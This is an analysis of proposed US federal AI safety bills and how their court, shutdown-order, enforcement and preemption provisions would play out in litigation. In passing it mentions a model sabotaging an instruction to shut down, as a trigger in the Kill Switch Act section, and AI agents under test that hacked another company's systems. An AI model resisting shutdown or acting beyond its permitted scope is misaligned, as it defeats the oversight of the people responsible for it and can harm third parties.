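| Status | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In House committee | In House committee | Anthropic is revising it |

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating a separate bill in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

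#### The June draft

The June draft would leave the most room for forum shopping. It required the Commerce Department to write rules on how developers report and manage catastrophic risks, but its frontier provisions didn't specify which court would review them. A trade association could therefore challenge the rules in almost any district where it had an affected member.

If a judge had canceled those rules, large developers would still have had to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, because the draft itself required both. But the draft also required audits twice a year by government-licensed organizations. Without valid licensing rules there would have been no licensed auditors, so one judge in Texas could have stopped the audits nationwide.

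The draft's frontier provisions would also have expired after three years, and developers would have had up to a year to publish their first frameworks. That would have left two years with the framework requirement fully in force, and a court that suspended it for one of those years would have cut that time in half.

#### The Kill Switch Act

Under Lieu's bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behavior that killed at least ten people. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could then petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

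The bill names a court but gives it no deadline. In Anthropic's challenge to its supply chain designation, the same court took 30 days to refuse to suspend the designation temporarily and 200 days to rule. If a shutdown order lasted that long, the company subject to it would probably have replaced the model before learning whether the order was legal.

The bill names the D.C. Circuit only for challenges to shutdown orders, so a company could challenge the department's rules in another court. One of those rules would require developers to build a way to shut down their models. If a judge struck down that rule, the department could still order a shutdown, but no federal rule would require the company to prepare for one.

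The first big case under the bill might be about what counts as an incident, because the definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI was testing the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July. The company could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could answer that the agents were no longer part of the test once they reached another company's systems. The bill doesn't settle this question, which is a serious gap because the answer affects the best-known incident of the year.

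#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend or limit a model if a catastrophe seemed imminent. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order could expire in roughly a month and a half (45 days), while a final one would usually run for no more than 90 days, with the option of renewal. The attorney general could sue in the federal trial court in Washington to enforce the orders, and courts would have to handle the cases quickly.

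These limits suit the speed of the industry better than Lieu's bill. But xAI waited 39 days for a Minnesota judge to rule on its request for an injunction, so a 45-day order could expire before an appeals court considered it. Judges sometimes decide a case after the order has expired if the dispute is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling. A developer that expected another order might persuade a court to do that.

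The bill has three sponsors from each party and was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model only if a judge in Washington agreed (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal trial judge that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

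Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. Judges normally give some weight to an agency's technical findings, so the clause would make the judge's own view of the danger decisive. The judge would also have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

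Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since the June export controls on its models ended before any court could consider them. Requiring the government to convince a judge first would prevent that, but in a real emergency the model would stay available while the judge learned about the case. A law could instead let an order take effect immediately and require the government to go to court within a few days, which would protect companies from arbitrary orders without leaving a dangerous model in use.

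Anthropic said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough".

### Who may enforce the law

A statute also affects the choice of court by deciding who can sue under it. Under the June draft, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who signed up could have sued developers for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. California's attorney general could have sued in a federal court in California, and Florida's in a federal court in Florida, as long as the general venue rules allowed it.

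But under the draft, if the Justice Department sued over a violation, states could not have started their own suits over it, and any they had already filed would have been put on hold. The hold would have lifted only if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore have shut out the states by filing a weak case in a court of its choice and settling it. A clause letting the states object to a settlement would have made this tactic harder.

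### Preemption, and what happens if part of the law falls

Preemption could change state AI safety rules more than any court reform. The June draft's three-year ban covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It did not cover state laws of general application, lawsuits under state common law, or rules on what happens after a model's release.

Judges would still have had to decide what counted as development. The draft defined it as work before release, including deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. That probably covers most of the safety framework that SB 53 requires. But SB 53's transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, and its duty to report incidents can arise months later, so California could have argued that those duties survived. A preemption clause like this one would give developers a new argument to use in court,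 but it wouldn't end disputes over state laws.

The draft would also have displaced state rules before all the federal ones took effect. The ban on state laws had no separate start date, while large developers had up to a year to publish a federal safety framework. During that year, the ban might have stopped California from enforcing its own framework requirement before the federal one applied.

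A successful lawsuit could create the same gap. If a court held that the federal reporting duties violated the First Amendment, it would normally strike down only those duties and, under the doctrine of severability, leave the rest of the law in force, including the ban on state rules. Congress could prevent the gap by displacing state laws only while the matching federal duty is in force. The June draft's preemption section had no such condition, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't need one because it displaces no state AI laws.

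Supporters of a federal law disagreed about this trade. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the June draft as one of the first bipartisan attempts to combine frontier safety rules with preemption. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but worse than nothing as written because of its preemption clause (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) rejected the draft as a basis for "productive dialogue".

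The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both displace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to Hashim. Anthropic's draft would go further by preventing state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft could therefore defeat Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. It could also defeat the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco. Anthropic is a defendant in that suit, but the nonprofits filed it about four weeks after the draft leaked. California's suit over OpenAI's testing might survive, because the state could ask for safer tests without asking a judge to suspend a model.

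### Three test cases

The table below shows how the main reforms would affect a developer's challenge to SB 53, a challenge to a federal AI rule, and a lawsuit like Florida's, in which a state sues a developer in its own courts.

| Reform | Challenge to SB 53 | Challenge to a federal AI rule | State attorney general's suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment across a district | Little change, since xAI's judge in California seems to have been drawn that way | Plaintiffs could no longer be sure of getting one judge | None |
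| Three judges when states from different circuits sue | None | Applies only to those suits | None |
| Three judges for all injunctions against statutes, as before 1976 | A single trial judge could not block the law | None, unless Congress also covered agency rules | None |
| All challenges in Washington | None | Ends the choice of court | None |
| Easier transfer | None, because the case belongs in California | Moves cases with no local connection | None |
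| Injunctions only for plaintiffs | Little beyond *CASA* | Little beyond *CASA* | None |
| Vacatur only for plaintiffs | None | The rule would survive for everyone else | None |
| Reasons for emergency orders | Judges in other states would know why the Court ruled | Same | Matters only if the case reaches the Supreme Court |
| Federal preemption | Could end much of the law | Makes it worse to lose the federal rule | Depends on the exceptions |

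Most of the reforms would affect only challenges to federal rules, because their sponsors were reacting to judges who blocked presidents' policies. The general venue rule already sends most challenges to a state law to courts in that state, so there is less forum shopping to prevent. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to states, so changing it wouldn't affect SB 53.

Suits by state attorneys general are harder for Congress to reach, because state courts set their own procedures and federal judges usually have no power over claims under state law. Congress can displace the state law, as the preemption bills would, or let defendants move more cases to federal court, as it did for large class actions in 2005. Companies tried to use the 2005 law to move suits by state attorneys general too, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in 2014, in a case Mississippi had brought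 over LCD screen prices. A similar provision for AI could send all ten states' suits against OpenAI to federal judges, but none of the four AI proposals is known to include one.
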